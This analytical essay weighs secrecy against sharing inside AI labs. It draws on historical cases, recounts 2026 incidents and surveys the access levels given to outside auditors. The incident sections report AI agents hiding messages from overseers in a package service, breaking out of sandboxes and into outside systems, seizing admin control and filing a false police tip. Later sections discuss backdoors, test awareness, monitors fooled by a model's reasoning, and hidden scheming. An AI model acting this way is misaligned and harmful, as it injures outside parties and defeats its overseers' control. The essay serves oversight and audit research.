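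The situation was a hidden profile, and lives were at stake. The army was reluctant to explain the process, so Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, told Feynman to say that the laboratory could not accept responsibility for the plant's safety unless the plant's staff understood how the process worked. The officer in charge thought about it for a few minutes and agreed.

Feynman also described a group of young technicians who ran calculations at Los Alamos without knowing what they were for. They solved three problems in nine months. After Oppenheimer got permission to tell them the purpose, they invented better methods, worked nights, and solved nine problems in three months. Feynman credited the explanation, but he had also taken charge of the group. He was also a famous storyteller recalling events from thirty years earlier, so the ninefold speedup isn't a reliable measure of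 the explanation's effect.

In 1997, a US commission on government secrecy, chaired by Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, reported that the government classified too much. It described secrecy as a form of regulation whose harms are hard to see, because the people it affects don't know what they are missing. It also argued that officials would protect the most important secrets better if there were fewer secrets overall. In a book the next year, Moynihan compared this secrecy to a market in which agencies treat secrets as assets and give them up only in exchange for others. Agencies in such a market have a reason to hoard information even when they aren't embarrassed or afraid.

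Employees who risk punishment for sharing too much, and get little credit for sharing well, have a strong incentive to read restrictions broadly. The 9/11 Commission found that by March 2000 the CIA had information that one suspected al-Qaeda member, Khalid al-Mihdhar, held an American visa and that another, Nawaf al-Hazmi, had flown to Los Angeles. The CIA did not put them on the government's watchlist until late August 2001, and both became hijackers in the September 11 attacks. That August, an FBI analyst told a criminal investigator that rules separating intelligence work from criminal cases barred him from joining the search for Mihdhar. The commission concluded that the analyst had misunderstood the rules.

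The commission wanted to replace "need to know" with "need to share". It objected that the old system assumed officials could know in advance who would find a piece of information useful.

All these accounts were written after a failure or near miss, when it was easy to see which clue mattered. Vaughan found that even the Challenger commission had selected its evidence this way. Fifteen working engineers took part in the discussion on the eve of the launch, but the commission took testimony only from the seven who had opposed launching. There is also usually no public inquiry when a compartment keeps a spy from learning anything.

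### The case for a small circle

The Manhattan Project built an atomic bomb in about three years, and most of its workforce of more than 100,000 did not know they were building one. General Leslie Groves, its military head, wanted each person to know only what the job required. At Los Alamos, however, Oppenheimer insisted that the scientists discuss the whole problem together, and he held regular meetings for the purpose. The project's success is therefore evidence for combining strict compartments between sites with open discussion among the people solving the central problem. That openness also contributed to a leak, as one of the Los Alamos scientists, Klaus Fuchs, passed details of the bomb's design to the Soviet Union.

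Sharing information more widely can also make large leaks possible. After 2001, American agencies gave many more people access to one another's files, and in 2010 Chelsea Manning, a junior army intelligence analyst, gave WikiLeaks about 250,000 diplomatic cables. The State Department responded by cutting off its cable database from the military network she had used, which reversed some of that sharing.

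Giving a risk report to more readers raises both the chance that someone spots a serious flaw and the chance that someone leaks the report. Suppose each reader has a 5% chance of spotting the flaw and a 0.2% chance per year of leaking the report. With *n* readers, the chance that at least one spots the flaw is 1 − 0.95^n, and the chance of a leak within a year is 1 − 0.998^n.

| Readers | Chance that someone spots the flaw | Chance of a leak within a year |
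|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23% | 1% |
| 50 | 92% | about 10% |
| 200 | over 99.9% | 33% |

Going from 5 readers to 50 raises the chance of detecting the flaw by about 70 percentage points and the chance of a leak by less than 9. This is worth doing unless a leak would be more than about eight times as harmful as missing the flaw. Going from 50 to 200, the minimum number of employees who must receive Anthropic's unredacted report, raises the chance of detection by 8 points and the chance of a leak by 23. On these numbers, that is worth doing only if a leak is less than a third as harmful as a missed flaw. That could be true of a report on a failed safety test, since leaking it might do some good.

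The rates are invented, and the calculation assumes that readers act independently. Adding readers helps less than the table suggests, because colleagues with the same training tend to miss the same things, and someone who knows that 199 others have the document may skim it. One specialist with a 50% chance of finding the flaw is about as likely to find it as thirteen ordinary readers together, and brings only one person's risk of a leak. A lab could therefore do better by choosing readers well than by adding more of them, provided that it can tell whose expertise is relevant, which again requires predicting who needs to know.

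Wide circulation can also change what authors write. Manis, Cornell and Moore (1974) describe an earlier experiment in which people read arguments for and against lowering the voting age, expecting to prepare a speech for an audience that favored one side. A week later, they better remembered the points that suited that audience. An engineer who would admit to four close colleagues that they don't understand a result might leave this out of a document for the whole company, or fail to think of it. The experiment varied the audience's opinions, not its size, so it only indirectly supports keeping drafts among a few people. The finding applies just as well to a small audience of executives who hope to hear that a model is safe.

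### Building advanced AI in secret

In AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo argues that the harms of secrecy come to outweigh its benefits as AI approaches human ability. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task, and thinks there is a good chance that a company will train one before 2030. If only a small group inside the company knows, few experts will be able to check whether the system is under control, and people who could object to how its owners use it won't know there is anything to object to. He therefore thinks secrecy increases both the risk of losing control of AI and the risk that a few people gain too much power.

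Kokotajlo no longer believes the obvious argument for secrecy, that announcing progress makes rivals race harder. He expects rivals to go about as fast as they can in any case, and the Chinese government to find out even if the American public isn't told. He points out that the Manhattan Project stayed secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. He has also said that security staff at major AI labs assume China has probably penetrated their companies already. If they are right, secrecy mostly keeps information from people who might have helped.

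One reader of the essay objected that Kokotajlo had the wrong rivals in mind. American companies probably don't spy on each other as well as the Soviet Union spied on Los Alamos, and a lab's disclosures could speed up its domestic competitors and the developers of open models. The objection is stronger against sharing training methods than against sharing test results, although even news of what a model can do may help a competitor. In August 1945, every government thinking of building an atomic bomb learned that it was possible. AI companies are already spending as if they expect to succeed, so they would probably learn less from a similar announcement.

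## What do recent incidents show about information inside labs?

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published accounts of several problems that had gone on for weeks or months before the right people knew about them. These cases help test whether need-to-know rules do the damage that theory predicts. A warning can get lost because the people who have it aren't allowed to share it. It can also get lost because nobody is responsible for acting on it, because it sits among more records than anyone can read, or because nothing like it has happened before and the person who reads it misses what it means. Neither company has blamed secrecy among its own staff for any of these cases, and the published evidence mostly points to the other explanations.

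### What OpenAI's staff knew before the Hugging Face attack

The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 used a trick that OpenAI's models had discovered in May. OpenAI meant its agents to work separately, but they found they could leave notes for one another in Artifactory, a service that supplied software packages to the company's test environments. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls this an unintended message board. That post and the longer technical report released with it give dates for what staff saw.

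An agent posted the first message on 12 May. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the board and also noticed agents reaching the internet when they weren't allowed to. OpenAI has not identified the team.

On 27 June a security tool raised an alert about a program checking many machines on the research network for openings. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, a test of hacking skills, and found that agents were using Artifactory both as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. By then, at least two groups at OpenAI had come across the board, including one that handled security alerts.

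Late on 4 July the agents' heavy use of Artifactory knocked it offline. The next day, responders discovered that the agents had gained administrator-level control of it. They shut the service down, revoked the agents' credentials, and had a rebuilt version running early on 6 July. The rebuild wiped the message board as a side effect. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July.

According to OpenAI, the board's existence and the significance of the agents' messages "were not apparent to leaders" in charge of detecting and responding to incidents at the time. WIRED reported that Dane Stuckey, the company's chief information security officer, wrote on X that "we weren't aware of the agent covert comms at that point". Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company believed it had fixed the problem.

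The lab had fixed a security flaw, but leaders who didn't know that the agents had been cooperating had no reason to check whether they could find another way to cooperate. By 8 July the agents had set up a new message board and were back on the internet, and from 11 to 13 July they were inside Hugging Face's systems.

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had been attacked, without naming a culprit. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a worried customer, to ask whether the attack had affected its data. On 19 July another security alert led OpenAI's staff back to ExploitGym, and at first they saw no connection with the attack. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. When they contacted Hugging Face, they learned that it had already replaced two of those credentials during its own investigation and had come across the name of an OpenAI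 server. The two companies identified the attacker by comparing the evidence each had.

### Why the warnings did not reach OpenAI's leaders

The evidence is strongest for unclear ownership. OpenAI acknowledged that weaknesses in how it responded to and escalated early warnings contributed to the incident. Its blog post says some early signals "should have" triggered an earlier response, while the technical report published the same day says only that they "could have".

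The ownership problem was probably worse because the behaviour was new. Security teams are used to reporting software flaws to the maker, and OpenAI reported the flaw in Artifactory to JFrog, the company that makes it, on 6 July. There seems to have been no comparable routine for agents that leave each other notes. OpenAI observed that such behaviour doesn't always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, and that recognising it can take several specialist teams. A researcher might see the notes as an alignment curiosity, while a security responder might see them as a side effect of a hacking test.

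The volume of data mattered less, since people had already found the board twice, but software could have raised the alarm again. OpenAI had monitors that read models' chains of thought but had not run them on these tests. It later calculated that its current monitoring system would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. However, OpenAI had already used what it learned from the investigation to improve the monitors' detection of this type of behaviour, so the result is weak evidence of how well they would detect a type it had not seen before.

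Need-to-know rules could also have played a part. If the team that saw the board in May was working on a project covered by OpenAI's tenting rules, its members might have hesitated to tell anyone else. No published source says that this happened, and it would explain only part of what happened. The responders on 27 June found the board themselves, and a rule separating researchers from security staff would not have stopped them from telling their own leaders.

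WIRED asked OpenAI why the staff who knew about the board apparently hadn't flagged it to Stuckey and other executives. A spokesperson repeated that, in hindsight, OpenAI could have responded earlier. METR and Redwood Research investigated the models' behaviour but did not answer this question either, because their scope excluded the earlier incidents during training and OpenAI's own investigation process.

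OpenAI has since begun adding a protocol for misaligned behaviour to its AI Safety Incident Response Plan, alongside its 30-minute targets for alerting staff and pausing suspicious activity. The protocol will set out which behaviours staff must escalate and how urgently. These will include attempts to get around a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents. The protocol will cover what employees notice as well as automated alerts, so a team that saw what the internal team saw in May should have to report it. It will also specify which teams must take part in a response.

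OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring for all training and testing in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. It is also working on a way to end a test automatically if the people it pages don't answer. These measures are sensible when it is unclear who is responsible for acting, but they are weaker against new kinds of behaviour because someone has to list the worrying behaviours in advance. In May 2026, that list might not have included messages hidden in a package service.

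### Transcripts that Anthropic had but had not read

OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack on 21 July. Two days later Anthropic started searching its own hacking tests for anything similar, and by the next day it had found the three break-ins it disclosed later that month. The break-ins involved six of the roughly 141,000 test runs it reviewed, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

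The tests ran in environments built by the security company Irregular. Anthropic had told Claude that these environments had no internet access, but they did. Anthropic attributed this to a misunderstanding between the two companies, neither of which knew the connection was open. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach hadn't noticed the intrusions either. The earliest of the three intrusions dated from April, so it went undetected for about three months. Members of Congress criticised this delay in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar. They also complained that Anthropic had been unwilling to give them information they requested.

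Staff came across the fourth incident while gathering transcripts for METR. It dated from January and had been in Anthropic's records for about seven months. The company's first search, which missed it, had relied on AI agents because there were so many transcripts and the company wanted to disclose quickly. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, more than 3,000 times as many as before. It found nothing else as serious, so the first search had missed little, but the company needed the second search to know that.

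Anthropic's staff probably noticed the gap because preparing a file for an outsider requires working out what a complete file would contain, whereas a search for bad behaviour can stop once some is found. Anthropic has not described exactly how they noticed it.

The main cause in this case was the volume of data. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had monitored some high-risk tests, including in real time, but had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. The four incidents involved seven runs. If a lab reviews a random 1% of its transcripts, the chance that the sample includes at least one of those seven is 1 − 0.99^7, or about 7%. Reviewing 10% raises the chance to 52%. These percentages are illustrative, since Anthropic did not give its sampling rate. They also assume that a reviewer would recognise the problem,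 which is generous because each run contained between about 10 and 34 hours of active work.

In the spring, Anthropic had moved roughly 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy, and it had been monitoring its internal coding agents. "What this work missed was evaluations," it wrote in August. OpenAI had also concentrated its chain-of-thought monitoring more on internal coding than on research work. Both companies seem to have assumed that nothing real could happen in a test environment. Anthropic similarly wrote that a test containing only fictional scenarios may appear to be low-risk.

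More monitoring does not help if people disregard the results. Before the incidents, Anthropic ran automated checks on its training environments for tasks that a model could cheat on. It found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed the flags as false positives, which left flawed environments in use for too long. It was also creating environments faster than its systems could vet them. When it froze changes for about a month in April, it flagged more than 10% of the environments in its production mix for problems.

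### When the first account is too mild

Anthropic's July post also shows how a report can mislead readers without anyone hiding anything. It described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, on the grounds that Claude had believed the real systems it attacked were part of a simulation. The evidence for this belief was largely Claude's own repeated written statements that the systems were simulated.

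Anthropic later withdrew that interpretation. Researchers had restarted the Mythos 5 model from points in the middle of its run and edited what it saw. Making it clearer that the environment was real made the model more likely to acknowledge that someone might get hurt, but did not meaningfully change what it did. The model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in a biased way that let them continue the task, and that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said it believed.

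Anthropic blamed the error on its wish to disclose quickly. That is believable, and a slower report would have left other labs uninformed for longer. Still, the first account was more flattering to the company than the corrected one, and outsiders could not run the experiment that led to the correction.

Software can make the same mistake. Anthropic tested new monitors that read models' reasoning after a run, and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. Separate monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught this kind of behaviour. A lab with hundreds of millions of transcripts has to use software to choose which ones people read, so an error like this could mean that nobody reads the most important one.

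### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 18 July Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, one of which was a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, the model filled in the tip form and wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page described no suspect. The police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (Anderson, 2026) reported that they then found it in the website's records, marked as spam.

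Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and notified the police on 7 October, according to police statements quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia*. The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable. Anthropic took 72 days to discover the tip and another nine to notify the police, 81 days in total.

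The two parts of the delay had different causes. During the first 72 days, nobody at Anthropic seems to have known about the tip, so nobody could have withheld it. The company's review began in July with hacking tests that were supposed to have no internet access, and only later expanded to tests that use real websites, according to the Japanese outlet ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題*. The transcript was in a category that staff had not yet searched. Staff may also not have expected this kind of harm. The model's instructions forbade it to log in, create accounts or submit anything destructive, but The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* quotes Anthropic as saying that the instructions did not rule out submitting forms.

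The nine-day delay is harder to excuse because the company already knew. ITmedia reports that the company finished technical checks before contacting the police. In July, Anthropic had taken three days after identifying the incidents to notify Irregular and the organisations that Claude had broken into. A spam tip was less urgent than a break-in, but a police department might reasonably want to know quickly that an AI had invented a witness.

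### Eleven months without filters or logs

The longest of these failures was an eleven-month gap in filtering and logging on Anthropic's contractor platforms, which the company disclosed in its August 2026 risk report. The Next Web reported that the gap affected 133 million chats.

Reviewers missed these chats because no logs of them existed. Even an employee with permission to read every log at the company would not have found them, so need-to-know rules can't explain the miss. The volume of data wasn't the obstacle either, though it had been with the hacking tests.

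Unclear ownership is a better explanation. A setting designed for one group of users had come to apply to another, and for eleven months nobody noticed that 133 million conversations had left no record. Someone whose job was to check that every platform produced logs could have noticed they were missing without reading any chats. Anthropic's February risk report left out the platforms, which may help explain why nobody had that job.

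### How each problem came to light

| Case | Time before the lab understood it | What led to the discovery or disclosure | Best-supported causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's message board | About 8 weeks from the first sighting | A security alert, then comparing evidence with Hugging Face | Unclear ownership, novelty |
| Anthropic's first three incidents | Up to about 3 months | OpenAI's disclosure | Volume of data, a misunderstanding with Irregular |
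| Anthropic's fourth incident | About 7 months | Gathering transcripts for METR | Volume of data |
| False police tip | 72 days | A wider search of transcripts | Volume of data, unexpected behaviour |
| Contractor platforms | 11 months | Disclosed in the August risk report | Unclear ownership, missing logs |

Secrecy between companies could have delayed several of these discoveries, even if secrecy within them did not. OpenAI's disclosure led to Anthropic's first search, which later grew to include the test that had produced the police tip. If OpenAI had disclosed nothing until its technical report on 26 August, Anthropic might have started looking five weeks later. After the Hugging Face attack, Meta also reported that its models had hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

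The published cases are not a representative sample, because in most of them a model had reached an outside organisation that could have noticed or complained. When agents took control of OpenAI's own Artifactory service, the company told JFrog about the flaw in July but did not disclose the takeover publicly until August, after the Hugging Face attack had given outsiders a reason to ask. Similar events that never affected an outsider may have gone unreported. A lab that searches carefully and publishes what it finds will also appear to have more incidents than one that does neither, so counting disclosures is a poor way to compare companies.

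This selection matters especially for need-to-know rules. If a rule kept an employee from hearing about a warning, that employee would not know to complain, and the people who had the warning might never learn who could have used it. The companies also wrote most of the accounts, while facing possible lawsuits and investigations.

Better evidence may exist in OpenAI's case. Attorneys general from 15 states asked the company to preserve evidence about the attack, WIRED reported, and Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed it for information. Messages sent between 26 May and 6 July might show whether the staff who saw the board told anyone and, if not, whether a rule about who could know had stopped them.

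## What levels of access can an outside auditor be given?

Unlike the staff in these incidents, who could open their company's own logs, an outside auditor sees only what the lab agrees to provide. For most auditors, this has meant sending prompts to a model and reading the replies. Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that this black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit, and later proposals build on their categories of access. Google had taken the other side in 2021 while lobbying on the EU's draft AI Act, claiming that there would always be better ways, such as input/output testing, to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code.

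### Black-box access

With black-box access, an auditor writes prompts, collects replies and counts failures. A lab can make these tests more informative, without giving access to the model's internals, by supplying a helpful-only version and turning off the filters on prompts and replies. The raw chain of thought can help show whether a model that failed a task was trying.

Suppose the auditor runs *n* tests and sees no failures. If the model fails at a rate *p*, the chance of *n* clean results is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

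After 10,000 clean tests, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.03%. If people then use the model 100 million times, the auditor can't rule out 30,000 failures, though the true number may be zero. To lower the bound to one failure in 100 million uses, the auditor would need 300 million clean tests.

Even this assumes that the tests resemble real use. Casper and colleagues point out that without extra assumptions, no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a black-box system. A model might have a backdoor, meaning that it misbehaves only when a prompt contains a certain trigger. If no tester uses the trigger, the tests won't reveal the problem, however many they run. Attackers also don't choose prompts at random, and one who finds a prompt that works can reuse it and share it.

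Models can also behave differently because they recognise a test, as O'Brien explains in *Evaluation Awareness*. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, studied this in OpenAI's o3 model. It reports in *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) that o3 took covert actions 13.2% of the time in one set of tests. The rate rose to 24.2% after researchers removed the reasoning in which o3 speculated about being in a test. If failures in real use exceeded failures in testing by the same ratio, the 30,000 above would become 55,000. That ratio comes from one model and one kind of behaviour, so the calculation only illustrates how wrong the bound could be.

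### Grey-box access

At the next level, the auditor can also read token probabilities, which saves the most work when a harmful reply is rare. If a model has a one in 10,000 chance of starting its reply to a dangerous request with "Sure", an auditor who can read that probability needs only one query, while an auditor who can only sample replies needs about 30,000 of them for a 95% chance of seeing it once.

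The same method works for whole replies, because the probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. A harmful reply of 20 tokens, each with a 50% probability, has a probability of about one in a million. An auditor would probably never see it in testing but could calculate how likely it was. However, the figure covers only one wording of a reply to one prompt, and dangerous advice can be worded in many ways.

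Fine-tuning, or training a model further on a small set of examples, can draw out abilities that the model doesn't normally show. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety training. To look for hidden abilities, the auditor tests the model, fine-tunes a copy on examples of cooperative answers, and tests the copy. If the score rises sharply after this brief training, the model probably already had the ability. The auditor has to choose examples that don't contain the knowledge under test, because otherwise the training might have taught it.

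Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) say in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that letting auditors fine-tune a model is especially useful when customers will be able to fine-tune it themselves. They also warn that the auditor's training examples could help someone misuse the model if they leaked.

Some grey-box arrangements include activations, which let an auditor train a probe, a simple classifier that looks for one kind of information inside the model. To build a probe for whether the model thinks it is in a test, the auditor would:

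1. collect prompts from obvious tests and from ordinary use,
2. record the activations at one layer for each prompt, as a list of numbers *h*,
3. fit weights *w* and a constant *b* so that 1/(1 + e^−(w·h + b)) is close to 1 for tests and close to 0 for ordinary use,
4. check the probe on prompts it was not trained on, then run it on the audit's own transcripts.

*Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) notes that asking a model whether it thinks it is in a test can reveal the test. Models also don't always mention what they have noticed. Apollo Research recounts that Anthropic studied its Mythos Preview model using probes and a tool that translates activations into words. Anthropic found unspoken awareness of testing at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for awareness that the model put into words.

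Probes can also provide evidence that a problem is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might flatter users by adapting to their politics. Transcripts can only show that it hasn't done so yet. If no probe can predict from the activations whether a user said they were conservative or liberal, the model probably can't adapt to the difference. But a simple probe may miss information that the model stores in a complicated form, and it may find information that the model never uses.

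### White-box access

Full access lets an auditor change activations as well as read them. In steering, the auditor adds a multiple of a direction *v* to an activation *h* while the model is running: h' = h + αv. One way to find *v* is to subtract the average activation on ordinary prompts from the average on test-like ones. The number α sets the strength of the change, and a negative α reverses its direction. If *v* has length one and the activation's component along it is 3, setting α to −3 removes that component. A very large α tends to make the model produce nonsense, so the auditor has to check that the model still works normally.

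Steering lets an auditor examine how a model would behave if it were less aware that it was being tested. Anthropic did this with Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview and found some increase in certain kinds of misaligned behaviour. Apollo Research wants labs that use steering in their own tests to offer outside evaluators an equivalent tool.

Gradients make it much easier to search for prompts that cause failures. If an auditor wants to add 20 tokens to a prompt and the model's vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, there are 10^100 possible combinations. A single gradient calculation gives a rough estimate of how each of the 2 million possible one-token changes would affect the chance of a harmful reply. The auditor tries the most promising changes, keeps the best one and repeats. The resulting prompts often look like gibberish, so human testers are unlikely to think of them.

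A black-box auditor can partly get around the lack of gradients by searching for attacks on an open model and then trying them on the closed one. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that this method produced several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2. But when such an attack fails, the auditor doesn't know whether a search on the closed model would have succeeded.

An auditor can also search for changes to the model's activations, rather than to the prompt, that make it misbehave. This is easier because activations can be adjusted by small amounts and tokens can't. The auditor can be more confident in a model that behaves well even under these attacks. If the model misbehaves, the auditor still has to work out whether any real prompt could have the same effect.

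None of this requires the lab to hand over a copy of the weights. Casper and colleagues call access "de facto white-box" when auditors can run any calculations they like on a model but can't copy its weights.

### Non-public information

Auditors also need non-public information from outside the model, which Charnock and colleagues divide into four types: training data, the settings of the deployed system, internal tests and safeguards. Knowing which dangerous topics were in the training data helps auditors choose which abilities to test. If a model doesn't answer a dangerous question, its system prompt (the lab's standing instructions to it) may show that the lab told it to refuse. Internal test results can reveal whether the lab published only its favourable runs. Labs can also save auditors work by sharing good settings for fine-tuning the model, which often take weeks to find.

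The amount of detail labs share with auditors varies widely. At the low end, OpenAI told METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results, and METR had to take this on trust. At the high end, a lab might hand over full test reports and transcripts. Even these are a poor substitute for access to the model. Charnock and colleagues note that a backdoor can be very hard to find with black-box tests even if the auditor has the whole training dataset.

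Researchers use the same terms for different things. Charnock and colleagues count access to the raw chain of thought as black-box, while Brundage and colleagues count it as grey-box. Casper and colleagues class fine-tuning as white-box access, Charnock and colleagues usually class it as grey-box, and Brundage and colleagues call it "outside-the-box". *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) uses "grey-box" for an investigator who has a system's logs, prompts and records of tool use but can't see inside the model. An audit report therefore needs to list the access the auditor received. The British defence think tank RUSI (2026) has called for common language and access tiers.

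The labels also make it hard to describe normal practice. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026), which covers AI systems of all kinds, lists grey-box access as typical for trusted third-party auditors. For the most advanced models, Brundage and colleagues found in January 2026 that outsiders often had only black-box access and that deeper access was highly limited.

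### Three levels of access to a model

Charnock and colleagues combine model access, information and time into three access levels. Each level includes everything in the one before.

| Level | Model access | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box access before release, checkpoints, helpful-only versions, raw chain of thought, filters that the auditor can turn off | Outline of training topics, system prompt, the model's tools and permissions, the lab's statements about its tests, design and performance of safeguards | At least 20 business days |
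| AL2 | Fine-tuning, control over sampling, token probabilities, the filters' responses | Detailed tool and sampling settings, description of internal test methods | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 | All activations, gradients and logits, fine-tuning towards any goal the auditor defines, direct access to filters | Breakdown of training data, design of the software around the model, full internal test reports and transcripts, filter thresholds, staff access rules | More than 20 business days |

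The paper suggests AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for models with significantly greater abilities, and AL3 when abilities have changed drastically or the release decision depends on the results. It ties the levels to three phrases in the EU's Code of Practice for AI developers. According to the paper, labs could offer AL2 now.

The paper lists some activations under grey-box access in general but leaves them out of AL2, so an auditor at that level couldn't train a probe. This is a significant gap because models often seem to notice tests without mentioning it. The paper describes AL3 as experimental, and as of January 2026 its authors knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box access on a closed model.

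### Four levels of confidence in a company

Brundage and colleagues instead grade how confident an auditor can be in conclusions about a company. Miles Brundage, formerly head of policy research at OpenAI, founded the AI auditing institute AVERI, which launched alongside the paper.

| Level | Length | What auditors get | What they could find | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions, chain of thought, logits, some documents, written statements | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, obvious failures of safeguards | Abilities that are hard to draw out, gaps between documents and practice, any concealment |
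| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access, samples of logs, computing records, full safety arguments, interviews across teams | Negligence, selective reporting of tests, broken policies in the areas examined | Problems in areas not sampled, hidden training runs, sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models, training data, internal safety communications, authority to examine anything | Most concealment, large hidden training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself, collusion, compromised hardware |
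| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, short-notice inspections, several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs | Entirely new methods of evasion, unknown flaws in cryptography |

The levels differ most clearly in what an auditor could conclude. At AAL-1, it might report that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, it might report that it had repeated the company's own tests and confirmed that the company followed its release rules. At AAL-3, it could report that the company had no undisclosed training runs above a certain size. AAL-4 draws on arms control, and its conclusions should hold even if the company is trying to cheat.

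The paper estimates, with very high uncertainty, that an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at AAL-1 and $1 million or more at AAL-2. AAL-3 and AAL-4 could cost several million dollars a year, and someone other than the company would have to fund them. The paper recommends AAL-1 for advanced AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. AAL-1 is similar to the outside evaluations that labs already use (Fortune, 2026). In January 2026, AAL-3 looked possible by early 2027 at best, and AAL-4 by late 2027, if significant investment began soon.

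Brundage and colleagues grade companies because an auditor can assess a model correctly and still misjudge the danger, which they call an abstraction error. For example, an auditor could have tested the public version of Claude with every available white-box method and learned nothing about Anthropic's contractor platforms, where the filters were off.

### One audit in both schemes

Access schemes can differ widely. For example, in its review of Anthropic's pilot sabotage report, METR (2025) received non-public evidence through existing internal documents, written answers to its questions, and interviews with key employees. The documents included the unredacted report and a draft of Anthropic's internal review.

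None of these is access to a model, so the review would fall below AL1 for model access. But an unredacted internal report is the kind of information that belongs to AL3. The scheme doesn't cover the interviews. Charnock and colleagues say labs needn't offer the same level on every dimension, so the scheme allows for such mixtures.

METR's review fits assurance level AAL-1. As an example of that level, Brundage and colleagues cite a METR analysis that drew on an unredacted safety document. Interviews and unredacted safety arguments are features of AAL-2, but METR was checking one report, and all the non-public evidence came from Anthropic.

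Conversely, a team with full access to one model's gradients for six weeks would have AL3 model access but might not get past AAL-1 if it knew nothing about the company's other models. Labs also have their own schemes. Anthropic is developing three tiers that also determine whether an auditor needs approval to publish, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

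### Time, computing power and interviews

Auditors have often had much less than 20 business days. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, lists the periods that labs and evaluators have disclosed. miclchen used an AI model for the research and checked some entries by hand. Britain's AI Security Institute had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. Apollo Research declined to give a formal assessment of that model because the necessary experiments would have taken too long to develop. METR had access to GPT-5 four weeks before its release in 2025, apparently the longest documented period for a recent model.

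A short access period weakens even simple tests. Suppose each test of an AI agent takes an hour and the auditor can run ten at once, day and night. In three days, the auditor can run 720 tests, and if the agent passes them all, the upper bound on its failure rate is about 0.4%. In four weeks, the auditor can run 6,720 tests, which lowers the bound to about 0.04% if the agent passes them all.

More computing power would help just as much, since an auditor that could run 93 tests at once could finish the same number in three days. But Brundage and colleagues report that labs often set very low limits on how fast evaluators can query a model. Some providers also switch to a weaker version when demand is high without saying so, so the auditor may be testing the wrong model.

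Some experiments are too large for most outsiders to run, so a lab may ask them to review its methods instead. OpenAI did this for certain worst-case tests, explaining that few organisations other than major labs have the infrastructure to run them. Reviewers can spot a badly designed experiment this way, but they can't confirm the results independently. Alternatively, a lab could lend outsiders the computing power to run the experiments themselves.

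Interviews can reveal how a lab makes decisions in practice. Brundage and colleagues suggest talking to executives, board members and the staff who run particular processes, sitting in on meetings, and having casual conversations with employees. An auditor who asked OpenAI's staff in June 2026 what had surprised them lately might have heard about the agents' message board. Written questions are easier to arrange, but they mainly help an auditor who already knows what to ask. METR got answers to more than two dozen written questions for its first review of Anthropic's February 2026 report.

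### Access to the training run

An auditor with full access to a finished model might still miss signs of a problem that were visible during training. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) proposes that outsiders also examine the later stages of training. The concern is scheming, in which an AI secretly pursues goals its developers don't want. A finished model could hide this if it misbehaved only when nobody was likely to notice and its reasoning was too obscure for people to predict what it would do in other situations. Signs of scheming might appear partway through training, while the reasoning was still readable, and then disappear.

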